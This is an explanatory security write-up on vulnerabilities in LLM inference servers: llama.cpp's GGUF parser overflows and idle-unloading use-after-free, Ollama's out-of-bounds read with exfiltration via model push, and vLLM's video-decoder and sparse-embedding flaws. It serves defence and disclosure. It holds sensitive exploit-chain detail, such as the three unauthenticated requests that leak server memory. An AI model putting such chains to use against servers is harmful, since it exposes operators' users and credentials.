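A table with two rows of three four-byte numbers has a stride of 4 bytes along a row and 12 bytes from one row to the next. The last number begins at byte 2 × 4 + 1 × 12 = 20, so the table occupies 20 + 4 = 24 bytes. If each row had 4 bytes of padding after it, the stride between rows would be 16 bytes, and the same calculation would give 28 bytes.

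For the 300-by-220 tensor of one-byte numbers, the strides are 1 and 300, and the formula gives

1 + 299 × 1 + 219 × 300 = 66,000

which a 16-bit counter turns into 464 as before. The real function used 64-bit sizes and did not check whether any of the multiplications or additions overflowed. llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) gives the example of a tensor that needs exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes) and for which `ggml_nbytes` returned about 4 MB.

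The parser checked a tensor's dimensions, but it limited the number of elements, not the number of bytes. In the 16-bit version, the check would have limited a tensor to 32,767 elements. A tensor of 30,000 four-byte numbers would pass, but it needs 120,000 bytes, and the size wraps to 54,464.

The advisory suggests either using arithmetic functions that report an overflow or dividing before multiplying. In the 16-bit version, 65,535 divided by 4 is 16,383, so a loader can avoid the overflow by rejecting any tensor with more than 16,383 four-byte elements before it multiplies.

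The advisory lists builds before b7437 as affected and b7824 as patched, without giving the status of the builds in between. Intruder, a vulnerability tracker, lists every build before b7824 as vulnerable, which is the safer reading. The timeline in Tokarev and Itach dates build b7492 to about 21 December 2025, and the March fix for the RPC server was b8492, so b7824 probably came out in January. Users who upgraded then were protected about two months before the advisory came out, but they were still exposed to CVE-2026-27940, which was fixed over 300 builds later.

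The severity scores for these flaws differ more than the flaws themselves. CVE-2026-33298 is scored 7.8 and the Talos flaws 8.8 only because llama.cpp's advisory classifies a downloaded model file as a "local" attack, while Talos classifies it as a "network" one. Both scores assume that a user must load the file. The score of 8.9 for CVE-2025-53630 is on the newer CVSS 4.0 scale and assumes that no user action is needed.

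### Why it kept returning

Most of the fixes dealt with a particular calculation. The parser and the code around it contain many calculations on numbers from the file, and programmers who correct one have no automatic way to find the rest. In the vocabulary flaw, even the existing check was wrong, because the conversion inside it wrapped. These errors are easy to miss in C and C++ because the compiler accepts `a * b` whether or not the result fits, and ordinary tests pass because the program works with every non-malicious file.

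`ggml_nbytes` was especially easy to misuse because much of GGML relies on it. The function is harmless when the program is running a model it has already checked, but when a parser uses it to check an unknown file, the check depends on a result that the file's author can influence.

The 2026 parser is much stricter than the 2024 one. *Multiple Vulnerabilities in llama.cpp GGUF Format Parsers* (May 2026), an audit that Nous Research's Hermes Agent produced automatically, quotes code that rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, limits strings and arrays to about a billion bytes or elements, and compares some lengths with the number of bytes left in the file. It lists six remaining problems. Most would at worst crash the program or use up its memory, and several require a 32-bit machine. The audit rates one as critical because a file could make the parser jump past the end of the file,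 but reading from there normally fails. The report appeared on a public mailing list the day the agent made its findings. Its list of existing checks is useful, but reports of this quality help explain why the maintainers refuse those written entirely by AI.

Comparing declared sizes with the length of the file is the most promising general check, because a tensor's data can't take up more bytes than the file contains. The loader still has to calculate the declared size without overflow, or a wrapped size will pass. The comparison would also catch a problem that overflow checks miss. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation* describes a 96-byte file that declares a tensor of about two terabytes. The size doesn't overflow, so the parser tries to allocate that much memory. The allocation fails, and llama.cpp shuts down the whole process, which the surrounding application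 can't prevent. This is only a crash, but it would be a nuisance for a service that loads its customers' models.

How the project handles reports may matter too. According to its security policy, volunteers maintain it on a "reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw. They fixed the flaws Databricks reported in 2024 in less than a week. In July 2025, Tokarev and Itach reported an overflow in `llama_batch_init`, a function that reserves memory for a batch of tokens, but the maintainers closed the report in January 2026 without a fix, and the function still contained an unchecked multiplication in June. The numbers it multiplies come from the application that calls llama.cpp, not from a model file, so the maintainers may have expected the application to check them.

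Every program with its own copy of llama.cpp's GGUF parser also needs each new patch. Programs that use a separately written parser, as Ollama did, need their own checks.

### Ollama's missing comparison

Ollama's developers wrote their model loader in Go, which normally stops a program with an error if it reads past the end of an array. Go's `unsafe` package lets programmers work directly with memory addresses, without such protections. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports that Ollama used the package only in the code that converts weights from one number format to another, and that this code contained the vulnerability CVE-2026-7482.

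The conversion is part of quantization, in which a program stores weights less precisely to make a model smaller and faster. Moving from four-byte to two-byte numbers, for example, halves a model's size. A user can upload a GGUF file to an Ollama server, have it create a model from the file, and choose a format for the weights. If that format differs from the file's, Ollama converts each tensor to four-byte numbers and then to the requested format, and writes the results to a new GGUF file.

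To convert a tensor, Ollama calculated its number of elements by multiplying the dimensions in the tensor's description. It passed the result to a conversion function written in C, which read exactly that many elements. Ollama never compared the number with the amount of data it had. If a file declares 1,000 two-byte numbers but contains only 50, the server reads 2,000 bytes, of which only 100 are the tensor's data. The other 1,900 come from whatever follows in the heap.

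Unlike most of the llama.cpp flaws, this one does not involve integer overflow. The multiplication is correct, but it uses false information about the tensor, so checked arithmetic would not have helped. The official description, as quoted by The Hacker News, adds that the offset could also be false, placing the start or end of a tensor's data past the end of the file.

llama.cpp's own parser might have caught this. Suiche (2026), in *Bleeding Llama*, published a post by an AI agent which argues that the C++ parser keeps track of how much of the file is left, whereas Ollama's Go version did not. A machine-written post is weak evidence on its own, but the code in the Hermes audit does include such a count. Ollama's developers seem to have moved to a safer language and lost a check on the way.

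### From a read to a theft

An out-of-bounds read is of little use to an attacker who never sees the data. In this case, Ollama saved the converted tensor, including the 1,900 bytes that didn't belong to it, to the server's disk as part of the new model's weights.

Cyera could recover the original bytes because the caller chooses the target format, and converting to a more precise format loses nothing. Most quantization conversions lose precision and would have turned the leaked text into nonsense.

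The attacker still had to get the file off the server, and could do so with Ollama's push function, which uploads a model to a registry so that other people can download it. The model's name determines the registry, and Ollama let the caller give a model made from an uploaded file a name that pointed to any server. Ollama also didn't check the address. The attacker needed three requests, to upload the file, create the model and push it. The push sent data from the server's memory to the address in the model's name.

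None of the three required a login. Ollama's functions for creating and pushing models are reasonable on a laptop, where the person using them is presumably the owner. On a shared server, they let a stranger choose what the server reads, where it stores the result and who receives it. If either creating or pushing had required a login, the read bug would have been a risk mainly among the server's own users.

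In Cyera's demonstration, three people were chatting with a model on a test server, and the pushed file contained their messages, system prompts and environment variables. Environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, often include API keys and passwords for other services. Some developers also connect coding agents such as Claude Code to Ollama, so everything the agent reads, including source code and tool output, passes through the server's memory.

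Cyera writes that an attacker can extract the entire heap, which is probably too strong a claim for a single attempt. The read starts where the real data ends and continues forwards, so the attacker gets whatever is there, and a read that goes too far will reach memory the process doesn't own and crash it. Repeated attempts would return different data. The official score of 9.1 reflects both outcomes, with a high impact on confidentiality and availability and none on integrity.

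The attack normally leaves few traces. NewMaxx (2026) notes in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* that the server logs no error and keeps running, and suggests searching network logs for models pushed to unfamiliar addresses. Both Cyera and NewMaxx recommend replacing every key and password in the environment of any server that strangers could reach before the fix. NewMaxx knew of no confirmed attacks by 10 May 2026, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the attack is hard to detect.

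The number of servers exposed to the leak depends on their settings. Cyera writes that Ollama listens on all interfaces by default and counts about 300,000 servers on the internet, a figure that needs a closer look later. But the CVE description, reproduced in Arawa's *Ollama heap out-of-bounds read in GGUF tensor parsing leaks server process memory* (2026), and Ollama's own documentation both give the default as 127.0.0.1. The CVE description adds that many operators change it.

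Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw. According to Cyera, it compares the number of elements with the actual size of the data before converting anything. It still doesn't require a login for create or push, so anyone who can reach the server can upload models and fill its disk. The same code may also have another flaw. On 22 April CERT/CC published Jeremy Brown's report of out-of-bounds reads and writes in Ollama's quantization code (CVE-2026-5757). NewMaxx found no public statement on whether version 0.17.1 fixes that one too.

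### When the fix came out and when people heard of it

Published accounts give different dates for almost every stage after the fix. The timeline in Cyera's article has an entry for 29 February 2026, a day that didn't exist. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), has automatic timestamps and is more reliable for the stages it covers. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks* gives a third date for the disclosure.

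| Stage | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama | 2 February |
| Ollama sends Cyera a proposed fix | 25 February |
| Version 0.17.1 comes out | 25 February, according to NewMaxx |
| Echo assigns the CVE number | 28 April in Cyera's timeline; reserved 30 April in the official record |
| CVE record becomes public | 1 May in Cyera's timeline; 4 May in the official record |
| Cyera discloses the flaw | 2 May in Cyera's timeline; 5 May on Cyera's advisory and in NewMaxx; 10 May in Daily Security Review |

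Most likely, the fix came in late February, the CVE record became public on 4 May and general disclosure followed on 5 May. The 10 May date is too late, because GitHub's *GHSA-x8qc-fggm-mpqg* (2026) shows that GitHub reviewed its own entry on 8 May.

Disclosure came about ten weeks after the fix, and much of the delay came from the CVE process. Ollama asked the researchers to get a CVE number themselves. They applied to MITRE on 2 March and, after nearly two months without a result, went to Echo, a company that can also assign numbers, which issued one within two days. The release notes for 0.17.1 did not mention a security fix, according to NewMaxx, though Cyera had warned Ollama about this on 26 February. Because Ollama is open source, anyone who read the code changes could have worked out the flaw, but operators who relied on release notes or vulnerability scanners had no sign that this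 update mattered more than others.

The severity rating varies by source and CVSS version. The vulnerability's record lists a score of 9.1 under CVSS 3.1, which is "critical", and 8.8 under CVSS 4.0, which is "high". GitHub's entry also rates it "high", while SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* lists a score of 9.3.

### Choosing a file and receiving one

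For a desktop llama.cpp user, a malicious GGUF file is like a malicious email attachment. It does nothing until the user loads it, which gives some protection, but users often load files from strangers. Tokarev and Itach observe that quantized versions of new models appear within days of each release, and that people who want one often have to get it from an uploader they know nothing about. llama.cpp's security policy recommends comparing a download's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with a known good value. A match proves that the file is the one the uploader published, so a file published by an attacker would also pass.

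The policy's main advice is to run untrusted models in a sandbox such as a container or virtual machine. The policy also excludes topics covered by its advice on secure use. Read strictly, this would exclude every malicious model file, but the maintainers don't read it that way. Gerganov published the advisory for CVE-2026-33298, which involves such a file, and rated it high severity.

With Ollama, the attacker both supplied the file and told the server to process it, so no user had to be careless. A sandbox around the server would not have protected the chats, because they were inside the sandbox too. Blocking the server's outgoing connections to unknown addresses would have stopped the push.

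Whether the llama.cpp flaws can be exploited remotely depends on how people use the software. A company that lets customers upload their own GGUF files and loads them with llama.cpp gives strangers the same opportunity that Ollama did. The 7.8 score for CVE-2026-33298 is based on a local attack that requires a user to load the file, but in this case the attack arrives over the network and the company's own server loads the file.

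## llama-server's idle unloading: memory freed while requests still use it

An idle model still takes up memory, which is wasteful when several models share one GPU or when people pay for cloud GPUs by the hour. In December 2025, llama.cpp's developers therefore added the `--sleep-idle-seconds` option to llama-server. With a value of 60, the server unloads the model after 60 seconds without work and loads it again when the next request arrives. The developer ngxson (2025) proposed the feature in *server: add auto-sleep after N seconds of idle*. A tester using a large model saw main memory use fall from about 44 GB to 0.4 GB, and GPU memory use from 32 GB to 0.7 GB.

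The server program keeps running while the model is unloaded. The tester, who had expected it to shut down and restart, called the new approach "much cleaner", but it is also riskier. When a program exits, the operating system takes back all of its memory, and none of its code is left running to misuse that memory. A program that frees only its model has to make sure that the rest of its code is no longer using it.

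llama-server does not always manage this. Tokarev and Itach found that a request can go on using part of the model after the server has freed it, which is a use-after-free. The flaw has two CVE numbers, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632.

### Awake at the check, unloaded at the use

llama-server receives requests on worker threads. A separate main thread takes tasks from a queue, runs the model and keeps the idle timer. A worker thread begins by checking whether the server is awake, and if the model is unloaded it waits for the main thread to reload it. Then it parses the request and splits the text into tokens. A lock stops the main thread from unloading the model during the check, but the worker thread releases the lock before it starts parsing.

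| Worker thread | Main thread |
|---|---|
| Finds the server awake and releases the lock | Idle timer is running |
| Starts parsing the request | Idle timer runs out |
| Is still parsing | Frees the model, including its vocabulary |
| Looks up tokens in the freed vocabulary | Waits for a request that needs the model |

The timer measures the time since the last task. A request apparently doesn't become a task until a worker thread has parsed it, so it can't stop the timer before then. Long requests take longer to parse, which gives the timer more time to run out.

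The model's memory includes its vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses. The server keeps a separate pointer to the vocabulary, a variable that holds its address. When the server unloads the model, it clears some of its other pointers but not this one. The pointer still points to the freed memory, which the program may soon reuse for something else, such as the text of another request.

If the server also cleared the pointer when it freed the memory, a late request would usually just crash the server. That would be safer, but a worker thread could still be using the vocabulary when the main thread frees it. Tokarev and Itach recommend both clearing the pointer and making worker threads hold the lock while they tokenize, so the main thread can't unload the model until they finish.

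CVE-2026-43631 covers the stale pointer in general. The second CVE covers six functions that bypass the task queue. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) lists these functions, which convert text to tokens and back, fill gaps in a text, apply a chat template, rank documents and count tokens. Worker threads read the vocabulary directly when they run them. According to Tokarev and Itach, this makes the race easier to trigger, but the same fix would resolve both CVEs.

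The developers knew that unloading was dangerous. While testing it on 20 December, ngxson found and fixed a use of a freed pointer in the chat template code. Another crash followed because some functions started work before checking whether the server was awake, so ngxson required every request-handling function to begin with this check. The rule deals with requests that arrive while the model is unloaded, but the remaining race starts after the check. ngxson had some doubts about the added complexity but thought it acceptable, and the tester merged the feature the next day.

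A day later, the tester approved another of ngxson's changes, *server: prevent data race from HTTP threads* (2025), which fixed several places where worker threads could interfere with shared data. So the developers were looking for this kind of bug that week and still missed this one. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it, because the server works correctly unless a request arrives just before the timer runs out.

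vLLM has a similar feature without the timer. In the examples in vLLM's *Sleep Mode*, the operator's own code tells the engine when to sleep and when to wake, and a vLLM server offers the feature only in development mode. An operator who chooses the moment can stop sending requests first.

### What Cyera demonstrated

The researchers confirmed the flaw with AddressSanitizer, a debugging tool that reports any use of freed memory. They then tried to place their own data in the freed block before a worker thread used it. On Linux this worked about once in 100 attempts, and the server then read from an address that their data determined. On macOS, which handles freed memory differently, the same approach was much harder.

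They stopped there and ran no commands on the server. The test also leaked no data, because the server didn't send back what it had read. Tokarev and Itach write that code execution would still require defeating ASLR and building a fake vocabulary that the tokenizer could keep using without crashing. The RPC server gives out memory addresses, which helps an attacker defeat ASLR, but the researchers had no such help from llama-server.

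VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), the official record of the first flaw, makes the stronger claim that attackers can execute code remotely. The record for the second flaw mentions "a crash or potential code execution", which fits the evidence better. In August CISA added an assessment to both records. It listed no known exploitation and judged that an attack could not be automated, but that a successful one would give total control of the program.

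An attacker would need a reachable server that has idle unloading switched on and gets little traffic. Other people's requests restart the timer, so a busy server rarely unloads its model. If the timer is set to 60 seconds and each attempt needs its own idle period, 100 attempts take at least 100 minutes. Some of the failed attempts would probably crash the server. This gives operators a chance to notice, and Tokarev and Itach suggest treating repeated crashes after idle periods as a possible sign of an attack. But many operators restart crashed servers automatically, which would let the attacker keep trying.

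Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* calls the window for an attack narrow and recommends switching idle unloading off. Installations that don't use it are not affected.

### The other eight findings

Cyera's article is inconsistent about the CVE numbers. It says VulnCheck assigned ten, from CVE-2026-43622 to CVE-2026-43632 with 43625 left out, but it also discusses CVE-2026-70640. Seven of the ten published records have numbers in that range, and the other three are CVE-2026-70638 to CVE-2026-70640. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Integer Overflow via new_1batch() in llama-android.cpp* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved CVE-2026-70638 on 4 August, three days before the article came out. VulnCheck probably replaced three of the original numbers shortly before publication.

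| CVE | Part of llama.cpp | Flaw | Status on 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-43631 and 43632 | llama-server | Use-after-free during idle unloading | Unpatched |
| CVE-2026-43627 | Core library | Integer overflow when reserving memory for a batch of tokens | Unpatched |
| CVE-2026-43628 | Core library | Integer underflow and out-of-bounds read while choosing a token | Unpatched |
| CVE-2026-43629 | Core library | Out-of-bounds write when restoring a saved KV cache | Unpatched |
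| CVE-2026-43630 | Core library | Out-of-bounds read when restoring saved state | Patched |
| CVE-2026-43622 | Android sample | Mismatched allocation and release of memory | Code removed |
| CVE-2026-70638 | Android sample | Integer overflow | Code removed |
| CVE-2026-70639 | Android sample | Crash from a null pointer | Code removed |
| CVE-2026-70640 | Android sample | Use-after-free | Partly patched |

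Tokarev and Itach name four of the five unpatched flaws, so by elimination the fifth is CVE-2026-43628. It is an integer underflow in the DRY sampler, which discourages the model from repeating itself. In an integer underflow, a subtraction whose result should be negative wraps round to a huge number. According to VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026), an attacker can trigger the flaw with an HTTP request, without logging in.

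The two flaws in restoring saved data resemble those in the GGUF parser. llama-server can save a conversation's KV cache to disk and reload it later, but the loader did not properly check the numbers in the saved file. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp b4882–b9058 Buffer Overflow in KV Cache State Restore* (2026) lists code execution as a possible result of CVE-2026-43629. The attacker must be able to write to the folder of saved files, so the flaw matters mostly where other users or programs share that folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) states the same condition for the read flaw and gives build b8487 as the first safe version.

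The Android sample contained the same lifetime error as llama-server. llama.cpp's developers had written it to show how an app can run a model on a phone, and dozens of projects copied it. The sample kept the address of the model's working data in one global variable, which every thread used. If a user closed a chat while a background thread was generating text, the app's interface thread could free the data that the background thread was still using. The code's lock did not cover this case. Tokarev and Itach report that they achieved code execution with the app's permissions. *CVE-2026-70640* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, scores the flaw at 7.3, well below the 9.2 for the server race, which the researchers did not fully exploit. The developers replaced the sample in build b7446. The new version runs calls from the app's Kotlin code one at a time, but its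 C++ code still has no lock, so the researchers consider the flaw only partly patched. Apps that copied the old sample stay vulnerable until their developers replace it.

### Closed reports and an uncertain fix

The dispute over disclosure began before idle unloading existed, with the July 2025 report of the batch overflow. The maintainers later closed that report without fixing the bug. In October 2025 Tokarev and Itach asked MITRE, which runs the CVE system, to assign CVE numbers to several llama.cpp flaws. MITRE issued request IDs but never assigned the numbers.

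On 7 January 2026 the researchers reported the Android flaws, and the maintainers closed the reports the same day. The maintainers had a better reason this time, because they had replaced the sample three weeks earlier. An advisory might still have helped projects that had copied the old sample.

The researchers reported the server race around April 2026, and the maintainers closed the report around May, again without a fix. Cyera's account does not give their reason. llama.cpp's security policy excludes llama-server bugs that can lead to denial of service, and a maintainer who had seen only a crash might have excluded the race on that ground. That reason would be weak once the researchers had shown that their data could determine where the server read. The maintainers might also have relied on the policy's warning about untrusted networks, but that reading would exclude almost any attack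 on llama-server.

ngxson, who wrote the unloading feature, also proposed the narrower policy in llama.cpp pull request 18752. The maintainers merged it four days after they closed the Android reports, but there is no evidence that those reports prompted it.

The researchers then went to VulnCheck, which reserved CVE numbers on 7 May according to Cyera and on 1 May according to the records. Later that month, a developer changed the function that unloads the model. The change, llama.cpp's *server : free draft/MTP resources on sleep to fix VRAM leak*, was meant to release GPU memory that the server had failed to free each time it unloaded certain models. Its description mentions releasing resources in the right order to avoid a use-after-free. But the race was still there when Tokarev and Itach tested build b9445 on 1 June, and five of their ten findings remained unpatched. They published their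 own patches for those five.

It is unclear whether llama.cpp has fixed the race since then. VulnCheck's records don't name a fixed version. Their range of affected builds ends at b9060, but only because that was the newest build when VulnCheck wrote the entry, whose text calls it "the latest". A vulnerability scanner that takes the range literally would wrongly report b9445 as unaffected.

In mid-November 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-43632* listed its packages of llama.cpp 0.7.0 and 0.9.0 as "undetermined", meaning Debian had not established whether they were vulnerable. The changelog of llama_cpp_ex, an Elixir library for using llama.cpp, matches version 0.7.0 to builds around b11900, about 2,500 builds after the one Cyera tested. It also records that llama-server's default port has moved from 8080 to 9931, which matters when searching a network for affected servers. Until someone confirms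 a fix, the safe choice is to leave idle unloading off, as it is by default, on any server that accepts requests from strangers.

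## vLLM's video and embedding inputs

vLLM's own code is mostly Python, but it hands much of what its clients send to compiled libraries. With a text-only model this isn't much. Clients send only text, and the server turns it into tokens and then into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

A model that accepts video needs a good deal more. If a client sends a link to a video, vLLM has to do the following:

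1. Download the file from the address that the client gave.
2. Work out what format the file is in.
3. Run the decoder for that format to get the individual frames.
4. Resize the frames and arrange them as a tensor of the shape that the model expects.

vLLM mostly relies on third-party libraries to process images and video. It uses Pillow (PIL) for images and OpenCV for video, and OpenCV relies on FFmpeg, a large collection of decoders. The file determines which decoder runs, so anyone who can send a video can reach decoders for formats the operator has never heard of. An attacker who takes control of a decoder can run commands on the machine that serves the model.

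Clients can also skip the decoders and send precomputed embeddings. The server uses a loader to turn the received bytes into a tensor, and the vLLM developers needed several attempts to fix a flaw in that loader.

### An error message and a decoder: CVE-2026-22778

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a copy of the vLLM developers' advisory of 2 February, describes an attack that combines a flaw that discloses a memory address with another that corrupts memory.

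When Pillow can't recognise a file as an image, it raises an error naming the object it tried to read. Python's default description of an object includes its memory address, and vLLM sent the whole message back to the client, so anyone who submitted a broken image received an address from the server's heap. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) estimates that the leak reduces the guesses needed to defeat ASLR from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker would probably crash the server only a few times before guessing correctly.

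The second flaw is in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can store the frames of a video. The format keeps brightness and colour in separate channels, and the colour channels often have a lower resolution. In a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with colour at half the resolution in each direction, the brightness channel has 1,000,000 values and each colour channel has 250,000. Labels in the file identify the channels, and OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the decoder followed them without checking that each channel's data fitted the memory reserved for it. If the labels were wrong, the decoder could write 1,000,000 brightness values into memory reserved for 250,000 colour values.

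This is close to Ollama's mistake with GGUF files, where the program also accepted a file's description of its own contents without checking it. But the faulty code here came from FFmpeg, and Google had published the flaw on 9 September 2025, nearly five months before vLLM's advisory. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected and already mentions possible remote code execution.

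vLLM got the decoder indirectly. OpenCV's Python package includes its own copy of FFmpeg, which was version 5.1 at the time. An operator who updated FFmpeg through the operating system would have repaired a different copy, and the one that vLLM used would have stayed vulnerable. Someone checking vLLM's direct dependencies would have seen OpenCV and might not have thought of FFmpeg at all.

Even the operating system's copy may not get a fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a repaired package for Ubuntu 24.04, but marks three older long-term releases "backport too intrusive", meaning the maintainers judged that applying the fix to the old version, without upgrading the rest of the program, would change too much. It lists 26.04 as still vulnerable. Application platforms inherit flaws in the same way. Dify, for example, has shipped an outdated PDF library.

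### Which servers were affected, and what the fix changed

The attack works on vLLM 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, but only if the server runs a model that accepts video. Servers for image models presumably disclosed addresses too, but the advisory lists them as unaffected because clients could not reach the video decoder.

Setting an API key did not prevent the attack, because according to the advisory it also works through `/invocations`, one of the paths the key does not cover. vLLM provides this path for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker, and it leads to the same functions as the protected paths. vLLM's security guide still lists it as open to callers without a key, so upgrading fixed the decoder but not the authentication gap.

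vLLM can also restrict the websites from which it downloads media. This would have blocked a link to an attacker's own site, but it is probably not a complete defence, since vLLM accepts some media inside the request itself. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical for three of the company's AI products and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards. OX Security suggests disabling the video model until the server has the new version.

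vLLM 0.14.1 fixes this by removing memory addresses from error messages and requiring a newer OpenCV release with a repaired decoder. Either change alone would have broken this exploit chain, but making both was sensible because FFmpeg has many other decoders, and the leaked address would have helped an attacker exploit a flaw in any of them.

Both the vLLM advisory and Red Hat score the flaw at 9.8. That seems fair for a server with a video model, but the score doesn't measure how many such servers there are. OX Security's headline refers to millions, but the article's only figure is vLLM's monthly downloads, which exceed 3 million. That count includes repeat downloads by automated builds, and many installations don't serve video. In an assessment included in MITRE's record and dated 3 February, the day after disclosure, the flaw was listed as having no known exploitation but classified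 as one that attackers could exploit automatically.

### Why anyone sends embeddings

A client that sends prompt embeddings converts the prompt itself instead of leaving that to the server. For a ten-token prompt and a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, the client sends a 10-by-4,096 tensor. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* notes that a model can also process embeddings that don't correspond to any token in its vocabulary. A researcher might train a list of numbers that steers the model better than any wording would.

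The client saves the tensor in PyTorch's file format and encodes it as text for the request. vLLM loads it with `torch.load` in a restricted mode that prevents the file from running code, the usual danger of deserialization. This mode doesn't guarantee that the numbers in the tensor are valid, and the vulnerability came from tensors in a sparse format.

### Sparse tensors and the index check

A dense tensor stores every element in order, including the zeros. A sparse tensor for a small table, with a position for each non-zero entry, might look like this:

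```
size:     3 rows, 4 columns
entries:  row 0, column 1 = 5
          row 2, column 3 = 7
```

To make this dense, PyTorch reserves space for 12 elements, numbered 0 to 11, and fills it with zeros. It then calculates each entry's place by multiplying its row by 4 and adding its column. The 5 goes to place 1, and the 7 goes to place 2 × 4 + 3 = 11, the last.

If the second entry were row 5, column 0 instead, the calculation would give place 20, nine places beyond the last element. If PyTorch doesn't check the row number against the table's size, it writes the 7 into memory that belongs to something else. A negative row number puts the write before the start of the table. An attacker who makes the tensor chooses both the position and the value, so this is more useful to them than an overflow that can only continue from the end of a buffer.

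PyTorch can check for this, but the check is off by default for speed, because it has to examine every position each time a program creates a sparse tensor. PyTorch's *torch.sparse* documentation lists graphs, pruned model weights (weights with many values set to zero) and point clouds as typical uses, and any of these can have millions of entries. The check adds little when a program has just calculated the positions itself, but it is useful when a server receives them from a stranger.

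When the check is on, it also catches other contradictions. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a tensor's row information specifies three entries but the tensor contains two, so PyTorch does not create it.

### CVE-2025-62164 and its repairs

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) credits Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team with finding that vLLM never switched the check on. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), a malformed tensor sent to the completions function of vLLM 0.10.2 to 0.11.0 could cause an out-of-bounds write when the server converted it to dense form, which could crash the server and might allow code execution. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* classifies the flaw partly as a "write-what-where condition", meaning an attacker can choose both the value written and its destination. That makes code execution plausible, but the advisories describe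 it only as possible.

According to the advisory, a change in PyTorch 2.8.0 turned the check off. That explanation must be incomplete, because PyTorch's *torch.sparse.check_sparse_tensor_invariants* documentation for version 2.2 already lists the check as off by default. The advisory may be referring to a narrower change in how PyTorch loads saved tensors. If it isn't, some vLLM versions before 0.10.2 could also have the flaw, so running an older version may not protect operators who accept embeddings.

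vLLM 0.11.1, which the advisory of 20 November 2025 names as the fixed version, did not add the missing check. It made the server refuse prompt embeddings unless the operator started it with a particular option. The same code change dealt with a second flaw, CVE-2025-62372, in embeddings made from images. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* explains that vLLM checked how many dimensions such a tensor had without checking their sizes. A tensor of 10 by 3,000 could therefore pass where the model needed 10 by 4,096, and it crashed the engine. That flaw had been there since vLLM 0.5.5.

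Switching a feature off is a good emergency measure. It protected everyone who didn't use embeddings, probably most operators, without requiring a correct new check first. But operators who needed embeddings had to switch the feature back on, which exposed them to the original flaw in a version that the advisory listed as fixed.

On 8 January 2026 a follow-up advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), called the first fix "not sufficient". vLLM 0.13.0 added the check, which rejects negative positions and positions outside the declared size. The follow-up got its CVE number, CVE-2026-56340, only when VulnCheck submitted a record to NVD in June. Until then, a vulnerability scanner that relied on CVE numbers alone would have reported 0.11.1 as safe whether or not the feature was on.

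The new check could fail as well. PyTorch controls it with one setting for the whole process. vLLM turned the setting on before loading a tensor and restored it afterwards, which is safe only if tensors load one at a time. But a chat message can contain several embeddings, and vLLM loaded them in parallel, so one thread could turn the check off while another was still loading its tensor. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) lists the flaw as present from a preliminary release of 0.20.2 and fixed in 0.26.0. The current code uses a lock so that only one thread at a time can change the setting.

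The scores for these three records fell from 8.8 to 7.5 to 6.3, although a bad position can reach the same unsafe conversion in all three. The difference comes partly from a newer version of CVSS and partly from judgement, since the first score reflects a possible takeover of the server and the other two only a loss of service. The first score is also based on the attacker having an account, whereas Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the affected function as unauthenticated, which it normally is.

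### Valid tensors that are too large

The index check rejects only positions outside the declared size, and the client chooses that size. vLLM's notes on the current code give the example of a 2.6-kilobyte request that declares a 30,000 by 30,000 table. At four bytes per element, the dense version takes 3.6 gigabytes. An attacker could declare a table of about a million by a million with one entry, and it would pass the check.

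vLLM therefore multiplies the declared dimensions by the bytes per element before it makes a tensor dense, and by default rejects anything over 2 GiB (about 2.1 billion bytes). Even this comes too late for one kind of file. PyTorch saves tensors in zip archives, and a few megabytes of compressed zeros can expand to many gigabytes while `torch.load` is still reading them. A separate check now adds up the sizes listed in the archive before loading starts.

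Refusing sparse tensors altogether might have been simpler. It would have made the index check, the lock and the limit on declared size mostly unnecessary, though vLLM would still have needed the archive check. Embeddings contain few zeros, so an ordinary client has little reason to send them in a sparse format, but the developers may have wanted to avoid breaking existing clients. The developers still warn in the documentation that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine, and they advise operators to enable the feature only for trusted users.

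### Each new kind of model brings its own input code

One vision model may need images at a fixed size and another may need them split into tiles, so supporting a new model often means writing new code to prepare its inputs. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes what went wrong with this code for Nemotron-VL, a family of vision models from NVIDIA.

Pillow's limit on the number of pixels in an image is a single setting for the whole program, much like PyTorch's index check. vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL changed this limit when it started, so a client could send an image that used memory without bound. This flaw, CVE-2026-116177, affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x and scores 7.5. The attacker needs no login and can bring the server down, but can't read data or run code. The server presumably has to be running a Nemotron-VL model, since other models don't need to run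 that code.

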